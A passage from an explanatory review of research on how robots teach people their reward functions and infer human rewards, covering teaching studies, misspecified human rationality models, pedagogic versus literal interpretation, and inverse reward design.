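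Lee and colleagues recruited 216 people and removed four outliers. In each of three tasks, participants learned about a robot from five to seven demonstrations, then predicted its path in six new environments. They knew which features mattered but not their weights. The table gives the share of paths that each of the four groups predicted correctly.

| Alternatives considered | Features introduced | Easy tests | Hard tests | All tests |
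|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-action changes | Together | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| One-action changes | In stages | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| The person's expectations | Together | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| The person's expectations | In stages | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.68 |

Choosing demonstrations based on people's expectations reduced accuracy on easy tests from 0.90 to 0.83 and raised it on hard tests from 0.37 to 0.44, across participants who saw the features in stages and those who saw them all together. Both differences were significant, but the overall effect was not. Introducing features in stages had no significant main effect either, but the loss on easy tests came entirely from the group that saw expectation-based demonstrations with all the features together. Participants also reported that expectation-based demonstrations took more mental effort. These demonstrations may have been too surprising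 early on, when people were still learning the basics.

The study was more successful at predicting which tests people would find difficult. It rated a test as harder when fewer of the rewards a person might still have in mind led to the right prediction. For the learner who thinks the lava penalty is anywhere from 0 to 32 steps, a two-step detour is an easy test because 94 per cent of the candidate penalties correctly imply that the robot will take it. A 12-step detour is a hard test because the robot crosses the lava, and only 38 per cent of the candidates imply that. People got 86, 71 and 40 per cent of the easy, medium and hard tests right, and they were less confident on the harder ones.

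### Testing the learner along the way

If a fixed set of demonstrations moves too quickly, the robot can check what the person has learned before continuing. In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024), a robot alternates demonstrations with tests. If the learner predicts the wrong path, the robot shows her the correct one, gives another demonstration of the idea she missed, and tests her again until she gets it right.

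The robot uses a particle filter over possible rewards to track what a person believes its reward is. The observer model combines elimination and reweighting. It gives equal weight to every candidate reward consistent with a demonstration, while the weight of the others falls exponentially with their distance from satisfying the constraint that the demonstration implies. The person's test answers also update the filter, so the robot can correct its estimate if it wrongly assumed that the person had understood a demonstration.

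After exclusions, each of the three groups had 68 people. One group saw only demonstrations, one also took tests and saw the correct answers, and one received the full method, with extra demonstrations and repeated tests. The median number of demonstrations and tests combined was the same in all groups. Lee and colleagues then measured regret on the paths that participants predicted in new environments.

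| Teaching | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.42 |
| Demonstrations, tests and corrections | 0.29 |
| Full method | 0.24 |

The full method reduced regret by 43 per cent compared with demonstrations alone ($p = 0.027$). Most of the benefit came from the harder of two tasks, in which a robot decides whether to fetch a skateboard before travelling to its goal. The method lowered regret on that task from 0.62 to 0.33.

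This is good evidence that interactive teaching improves prediction in unseen environments, but weaker evidence that modelling the learner's beliefs helps. The group that only saw demonstrations had no practice at predicting paths, which the final tests required. Tests with corrections alone provided about 70 per cent of the reduction in regret, although the group that received them did not differ significantly from either of the others.

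Participants' ratings of their own understanding didn't differ significantly between the groups. A robot therefore can't rely on asking people whether they understand it.

### Stating the reward outright

A robot that knows its reward could also tell people the weights. This works well in the lava example, where anyone who knows that lava is as bad as 10.5 steps can compare it with the length of a detour. It would not work for the car in Huang and colleagues' study. The car's weights were −64 for nearness to the other car, −0.1 for acceleration, −1 for changes of speed, −0.1 for turning and −0.5 for distance from its goal. Huang and colleagues describe the car as not overly cautious, even though the −64 makes it sound timid. A passenger couldn't tell from these numbers whether the car will merge ahead or behind, because she would also need to know how it measures each feature and then plan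 a route.

*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) divides explanations into those that describe the reward and those that show behaviour. A description can list every weight, list only the most important ones, or combine several features into a broader concept such as "safety". To show behaviour, a robot can demonstrate whole trajectories, show its actions in important states, or break down an action's expected reward by feature. Sanneman and Shah predicted that descriptions would work better for simple rewards and environments, and that showing behaviour would work better for complex ones. They proposed an experiment to test this, and a later paper, *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), compares many techniques in scenarios that vary in complexity.

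They also proposed measuring a person's understanding in four ways. She describes in her own words how the robot decides, picks the relevant features from a list and weights them, chooses the best of several trajectories, and produces the best trajectory herself. The first two test whether she knows the reward and the last two whether she can use it. The formula for the fourth measure is

$$1-\frac{R(\xi^*)-R(\xi^H)}{R(\xi^*)},$$

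where $\xi^*$ is the optimal trajectory and $\xi^H$ is hers. It works only if the optimal reward is positive. If the best route earns −6 and hers earns −10, she scores 1.67, more than the 1 she would get for a perfect answer. Dividing by the absolute value of $R(\xi^*)$ would fix this.

People may need more than one kind of explanation. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), 124 people watched an agent play a simple strategy game. Some saw maps of what the agent was attending to, some saw bars that split its predicted reward into types, some saw both, and a control group saw neither. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the control group. Lee and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, which suggests that people understand a robot's policy better when they see demonstrations along with the numerical reward.

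### Attempts from 2025 and 2026

Several recent papers develop these ideas without showing that they improve people's predictions. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025) proposes a fully Bayesian method for choosing which states and actions to show a user, but the method has not yet been tested on people. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2025), in *Improving the Transparency of Robot Policies Using Demonstrations and Reward Communication*, examine combining demonstrations of a robot's behaviour with statements of its reward.

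In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot arm tells people in words which features have an importance it is unsure of, and people then give it demonstrations. The study compares this with letting people watch the robot act on its current reward. It measures how much true reward the robot's chosen trajectories earn after it learns from the demonstrations, so it doesn't test whether people can predict what the robot will do.

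Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, measured how well people could predict the robot's path. In mathematics teaching, students often remember a method better after explaining and correcting someone else's mistake. Narayan applied this to Lee and colleagues' delivery and skateboard tasks. During teaching, one group predicted the robot's path, a second group also explained their predictions, and a third saw a wrong path, then explained and corrected it. The wrong paths came from the most common mistakes in Lee and colleagues' data, such as cutting through mud when a detour would have earned a higher reward.

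The study had 39 participants, and 30 returned for a second test a day or more later. Teaching method had no significant effect on the number of correct paths or on regret in either test. The two groups that gave explanations improved slightly between the tests, while the first group got worse. Narayan's abstract presents this as better retention, but the difference was far from significant ($p = 0.59$ for correct paths and 0.23 for regret), and one group had only eight people left. Narayan estimates that a proper study would need 20 to 40 people per group.

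The written explanations are more informative about how people reason. Two coders sorted 363 of them and agreed on 78 per cent of those both had read. Of the 25 participants who gave explanations, 15 mostly discussed the costs and benefits of features, as someone inferring a reward would, and only two mostly referred back to earlier demonstrations. The 15 tended to predict better than most of the others, as in Lage and colleagues' grid. Narayan takes this as support for modelling people as reward learners. The evidence supports that for small grids with visible features, but the medical task suggests that people may fall back on copying when they can't work out what the robot's actions will do.

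## What goes wrong when the model of the other party is false?

A robot relies on a model of a person both when it teaches and when it learns. A bad model led to poor teaching in Huang and colleagues' driving study, where real people learned little from an example that would have taught a perfect learner everything. A robot that learns with a false model can become confident in the wrong reward and then act on it.

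### Overestimating how carefully someone chooses

Suppose a robot considers two reward functions equally probable. Both subtract 1 per step, and one also subtracts 3 per lava cell. That one is correct, because lava is in fact harmful. The robot watches the designer choose once between a 4-step route over one lava cell and a 6-step detour. Her true rationality parameter $\beta$ is 1, so she takes the detour with probability 0.73 and otherwise mistakenly crosses the lava. The table gives the robot's probability that lava is harmful.

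| $\beta$ the robot assumes | If she takes the detour | If she slips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.007 |

Suppose she makes a mistake, and the robot must then choose between a 4-step route over five lava cells and a 6-step detour. A robot that maximises its average reward takes the detour if it assumed a $\beta$ of 0.1 or 1, because even a 23 per cent chance of losing 15 outweighs the two extra steps. If it assumed a $\beta$ of 5, it crosses the lava, and its regret is 13.

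Assuming too low a value also causes mistakes. If the next route crosses only one lava cell, the robot should take the detour when its probability that lava is harmful is above two thirds. With an assumed value of 0.1, that probability never gets that high, so the robot crosses the lava even after watching the designer go around it.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) recommends assuming a $\beta$ that is too low rather than too high. It proves that after the person makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward falls at least exponentially as the assumed $\beta$ rises. It also claims that if the person never makes mistakes, the true reward has the highest likelihood of all candidates whatever $\beta$ the robot assumes, but this is wrong in general. If someone with a lava weight of −3 takes the detour, a robot that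 assumes $\beta = 1$ gives her choice a likelihood of 0.73 under the true weight but 0.9997 under a weight of −10. Underestimating $\beta$ therefore makes extreme preferences look more probable than they are.

In the grid-world experiments, the robot first estimated $\beta$ from a simulated person's feedback on four rewards it already knew, with five pieces of feedback for each. It then used five more to learn an unknown reward. When people made many mistakes, using the estimated $\beta$ gave significantly lower regret than assuming the default of 1, and about the same regret as knowing the true $\beta$. The best kind of feedback also depended on $\beta$, since comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when people were careless but less informative when they were careful. A robot that always starts by asking for demonstrations may therefore be requesting the less informative kind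 of feedback.

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) prove that a learner that assumes a noisily rational person ranks all policies correctly even if its $\beta$ is wrong. Their theorem is compatible with the results above because it assumes unlimited data, whereas the robot saw one choice. The theorem also lets the learner make up for a wrong $\beta$ by rescaling all the weights, which leaves the exchange rates between steps and lava unchanged.

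Fixing the step weight at −1 removes that freedom. Suppose the true lava weight is −3 and the person's true $\beta$ is 0.5, so that she takes the 6-step detour 62 per cent of the time. With unlimited observations of this one choice, a robot that assumes $\beta = 1$ infers a lava weight of −2.5, and one that assumes $\beta = 0.1$ infers −7. Leaving the scale of the weights free is safer when $\beta$ is uncertain.

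### When do small errors stay small?

No model of a person is exactly right, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model gives a slightly wrong reward. Skalse and Abate show that if the learner only needs the best policy in the same environment, the assumption of noisy rationality tolerates more than a wrong $\beta$, as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. But the assumption that people always choose optimally tolerates no error.

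Under either assumption, even a tiny mistake in the discount factor can make the inferred reward badly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that the error can be about 0.5 or more, on a scale where 0 means the reward ranks all policies correctly and 1 means it ranks them in reverse.

For example, suppose a reward function gives 900 for entering a tunnel and subtracts 1,000 at the exit one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two amounts cancel, so a learner that assumes 0.9 can add this pair to any reward function without changing how well that function fits the person's behaviour. If the person's discount factor is really 0.89, the pair is worth 10 to her, which could outweigh everything she cares about. Mistakes about the environment's dynamics have a similar effect, because bonuses and penalties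 for the different outcomes of an action may cancel only under the assumed probabilities.

Skalse and Abate also prove that a small error in the observed behaviour can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. Suppose a person with $\beta = 1$ takes the left of two routes 51 per cent of the time, but the robot estimates 49 per cent and so gets her preference backwards. If nothing else is at stake, this counts as the largest possible error, because their measure does not depend on the size of a reward. But the mistake would hardly matter, because the left route is worth only 0.04 more to her.

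Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they begin with a bad case. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the learner assumes but whose true reward is far from the one it infers. In their example, when the person's reward falls in a certain range, she is a billion times as likely to take the observed action, but this applies to such a narrow interval of actions that her overall behaviour barely changes. Real people are unlikely to have a bias aimed at exactly the actions that ended up in the data.

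Their main result gives conditions that exclude such cases. Let $\theta^*$ be the reward parameters that the learner would infer with a perfect model $\pi^*$ of the person, and $\tilde\theta$ those it infers with its actual model $\tilde\pi$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\right].$$

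The Kullback–Leibler divergence on the right measures how badly the model predicts the person's actions in the states she visits. The constant $c$ measures how sharply the fit worsens as the parameters move away from their best values. The result requires $c$ to be positive and a single reward to fit the data best. Roughly, steadily raising the reward for something must never make an action less likely and then more likely again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where this condition fails.

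In an environment without lava, $c$ is zero and the bound places no limit on the error in the lava weight. Even when $c$ is positive, the guarantee can be too loose to be useful. For four actions and rewards of at most 1, Hong and colleagues' formula allows a divergence of up to 7.3 if the learner mistakes a discount factor of 0.89 for 0.9. A model that assigned equal probability to all four actions would have a divergence of at most 1.4.

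Hong and colleagues' experiments gave better results than the bound guarantees. In three grid worlds, simulated people underestimated how often their moves would go astray, or were short-sighted. In a game about landing a spacecraft, ten real people tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate these ten people, then moved the learner's model step by step from near-optimal play towards that policy. As they did, the error in the inferred reward shrank. However, each experiment had only one unknown number, either the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad, so the inference had few ways to go wrong.

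Skalse and Abate object that in most real problems many rewards fit the data equally well, and that a small distance between two sets of parameters does not mean the rewards agree. Both objections are fair, but the two results are compatible. The tunnel reward causes harm because it leaves no trace in the behaviour the learner sees, which Hong and colleagues' conditions rule out. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a restricted hypothesis space might rule it out too. If rewards consist only of weights on steps, grass and lava, the tunnel pair cannot arise. Small errors are therefore most likely to stay small when the reward has few parameters and the training environments make each one affect what the person does.

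### Is she teaching or just acting?

Even a person who chooses carefully may be either pursuing her own goal or teaching the robot. Suppose a robot doesn't know whether it may walk on grass, and its owner can reach her destination equally quickly over the grass or along the pavement. If grass is allowed and she is just walking, she is equally likely to take either route. If she is teaching the robot, she walks on the grass to show that it is allowed.

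Now she takes the pavement. A robot that assumes she is just walking assigns a probability of 1/3 to grass being fine, if it previously considered grass equally likely to be fine or forbidden. A robot that assumes she is a perfect teacher is certain that grass is forbidden, because otherwise she would have walked on it.

The formal setting for this is the *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* game, which Hadfield-Menell, Russell and others introduced in 2016. The person and the robot share a reward function that only the person knows, so she has a reason to choose informative actions and the robot has a reason to interpret them as informative. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) calls people and robots *literal* if they ignore these reasons and *pedagogic* if they take them into account. Fisac and colleagues (2018) also developed robots of the second kind, which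 they call *pragmatic*.

Each side can model the other to any depth. Suppose a person chooses each route in proportion to the probability that a literal robot, seeing it, would give to the truth. When grass is allowed, she takes it three times out of four. A robot that accounts for this and sees her on the pavement gives a probability of 1/5 that grass is allowed, where the literal robot would give 1/3. Another round of modelling lowers this to 1/7, and further rounds bring it towards zero. In theory, both sides do better with deeper modelling, provided their depths match.

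Suppose the robot must decide whether to cross a lawn. Crossing gains 3 if grass is fine and loses 1 if it is forbidden, while going around gains nothing. After seeing its owner on the pavement, a literal robot assigns a probability of 1/3 to grass being fine. It crosses because the expected gain, $3 \times 1/3 - 1 \times 2/3$, is positive, but a pedagogic robot goes around after the same observation. Both robots cross if they saw her on the grass.

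| What she is doing | What the robot assumes | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Teaching | 1.5 |
| Teaching | Just walking | 1 |
| Just walking | Just walking | 1 |
| Just walking | Teaching | 0.75 |

Milli and Dragan prove that this order holds, with ties allowed, in every game where both sides have the same payoff. The pedagogic robot makes the best possible response to a teacher. When the robot is literal, teaching does at least as well as just walking, because otherwise the person would just walk. And the literal robot makes the best possible response to someone who is just walking. So mistaking a teacher for a walker is never worse than mistaking a walker for a teacher.

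In the example, the pedagogic robot has the higher average gain if more than a third of people are teaching, so the comparison of the two mistakes doesn't mean that a robot should always be literal.

The literal robot did better with real people than the theory predicts. Milli and Dragan used data from an experiment by Ho and colleagues (2016), in which 60 people moved through a grid with a goal worth 10 points. The grid had tiles of three colours, and each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, which gives eight possible reward functions. Some participants just earned points. Others knew that a learner would watch them and that they would receive the learner's points as a bonus. These teachers tended to visit several safe colours and walk in loops over them.

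The pedagogic robot inferred the reward significantly less accurately from people who were just earning points than the literal robot did from people who were teaching. It also did slightly, but not significantly, worse than the literal robot when people were teaching. One reason may be that the pedagogic model was a better fit than the literal model for only 70 per cent of the teachers. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot was still ahead in the simulation, so the mixture explains only part of the result.

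The proof applies at any depth, so it is also relevant to Filan's question about designers who know that the robot will interpret their proxy. If a robot cannot tell whether its designer knows this, it is safer to assume that she doesn't.

When the robot is the teacher, the person watching may mistake its ordinary behavior for a demonstration chosen to teach her something. If a robot car stays in one lane on a quiet trip, for example, its passenger might conclude that it never overtakes. The car could prevent this by telling her when it is demonstrating.

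### When no candidate is right

Suppose a robot's hypothesis space covers only steps and grass. Its owner takes a 6-step route over two cells of grass because the 4-step route, which has no grass, has a puddle. The robot assumes $\beta = 1$ and at first considers two grass weights, 0 and −2, equally probable. Her choice is a mistake under both weights, but a smaller one if she doesn't mind grass, so the robot becomes 98 per cent sure that she doesn't.

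Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, propose that the robot infer $\beta$ along with the reward:

$$P(\theta,\beta\mid u)\;\propto\;P(u\mid\theta,\beta)\,P(\theta,\beta),$$

where $u$ is what the person did and $\theta$ the candidate reward. If the robot's candidates explain her behaviour well, $\beta$ comes out high for at least one of them. If $\beta$ is low for all of them, she probably cares about something that the robot doesn't represent.

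If the robot in the example also considers $\beta = 0$, under which she chooses at random (like the "something else" candidate in Block Words), and all four combinations start out equally probable, the probability that $\beta$ is 0 rises to 0.89 after her first choice. After three such choices it is 0.99, and the probability that she doesn't mind grass is still about one half. The robot has correctly learned that it does not understand her. After the same three choices, a robot with $\beta$ fixed at 1 would be more than 99.99 per cent sure of something it has no good evidence for.

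The extra caution slows learning when the candidates are adequate. If on three occasions she takes a 6-step route without grass instead of a 4-step route over two grass cells, the robot with a fixed $\beta$ is 99.8 per cent sure that she minds grass, while the robot that also considers $\beta = 0$ is 86 per cent sure.

Bobu and colleagues applied the method to a seven-joint robot arm. In one scenario, a person pushes the arm down to keep a cup close to the table, but the robot's candidate rewards don't include distance from the table. A robot with a fixed $\beta$ would treat the push as evidence about the features they do include, whereas their robot can discount it.

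The method can miss a problem when some candidate happens to explain the behaviour fairly well, because the robot then takes the mismatch for slight noise. Bobu and colleagues expect this to happen more often with a larger hypothesis space, and think that only much more input from the person can resolve it. A low $\beta$ is also ambiguous, since a careless person produces one too. The two cases differ in consistency, because someone avoiding puddles makes the same "mistake" every time, while a careless person's mistakes vary.

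The robot cannot get this warning from a single proxy reward. As long as the proxy is one of the robot's candidate rewards, that candidate explains the designer's choice perfectly. $\beta$ would come out low only if she wrote proxies for several environments and no single reward could fit them all.

### Do designers make the errors that the model expects?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the designer's proxy works well in the training environment, but 53 per cent of Booth and colleagues' experts wrote one that didn't. That failure rate alone does not refute the observation model, which allows for mistakes. If only one in 100 proxies led to the intended policy and all the others lost the same amount of true reward, someone choosing at random would succeed 1 per cent of the time. A designer who succeeded 47 per cent of the time would fit the model, with $\beta$ times the loss equal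 to about 4.5.

The kind of mistake is the bigger problem. Suppose the faulty reward makes an agent stand at the water and drink for 100 time steps, so that it is never fed. A better policy would keep it fed for 50 steps and free of thirst for 50. An inverse reward design (IRD) robot might initially give equal probability to two explanations: the designer wants the agent fed, or she wants it not to be thirsty. If half of the possible proxies lead to each policy, then even with a $\beta$ of 0.1 the robot becomes 99.3 per cent sure that she cares about thirst. A lower $\beta$ would make the robot less sure, but the robot would still favour the wrong explanation.

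Experts tend to overfit a reward to one learning algorithm. Such a reward can produce good behaviour in the training runs that the designer watches and bad behaviour once a stronger algorithm optimises it. The designer approved the behaviour in those runs, so an IRD robot should compute its feature counts from logs of them, if they exist, instead of planning optimally with the proxy. The problem definition allows this because it includes a model of the agent that the designer had in mind.

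*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) presents two simple scripts for a simulated humanoid, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place. Under the benchmark's rewards for walking and crawling, these scripts scored about as well as the best trained policies. If an IRD robot took the hopping script as its example of what the proxy rewards, it would conclude that the benchmark's designers wanted the humanoid to hop while facing backwards, which nobody would have approved after watching it.

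The systems that paper compares use a language model to write the reward, so the observation model would have to describe a language model's mistakes. The paper suggests that successive revisions mostly adjust the coefficients of a weighted sum. If so, a feature missing from the first version will probably be missing from later ones too, so the revisions are not independent evidence.

### Modelling the errors themselves

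A robot could try to learn both what a person wants and how she errs, but different combinations of the two can produce the same behavior. A person who avoids lava might dislike it and choose well, or love it and always choose badly. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that a preference for simple explanations does not solve this problem when the learner has only one set of data. Hong and colleagues cite Shah and others (2019), who tried to learn people's biases from demonstrations on similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

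A learner can infer a person's reward much better if it knows what type of error the person makes. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with various biases and compared a learner that knew the bias with one that always assumed noisy rationality with $\beta = 10$. The false assumption harmed inference far more than the biases themselves, some of which made the reward easier to infer. For example, a person who looks at most four steps ahead walks to a small reward nearby because she cannot see a larger one further away. A learner that assumes she sees both infers that the distant reward is not much better.

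Researchers can find out which errors people make by asking them to pursue a known reward, as Ghosal and colleagues did to estimate $\beta$. But the model that best predicts behaviour is not always the best for inferring rewards. Milli and Dragan prove this with an example of two rewards and three behaviours. One behaviour occurs only under the first reward, one only under the second, and one under both. A model can predict better overall because it is more accurate about how often an unambiguous behaviour occurs, but this doesn't help it infer the reward, and it can still be wrong about the ambiguous behaviour. In their nine observations, the model that predicts better gives the true rewards a joint probability of 0.125, and the other gives them 0.148. (The paper prints an exponent that would make the second figure 0.099 and reverse the result, but the probabilities in its tables give 0.148.)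 A model of people's errors should therefore also be tested directly on whether it recovers rewards that the researchers already know.

For written rewards, some suitable data already exist. Ratner and colleagues chose the true reward in their studies, so researchers could use their participants' proxy rewards to estimate $\beta$, look for systematic errors, and test whether an IRD posterior gives the true reward a reasonable probability. But the participants were copying a given trajectory, so these data lack the most important kind of mistake, a wrong idea of what the robot should do.
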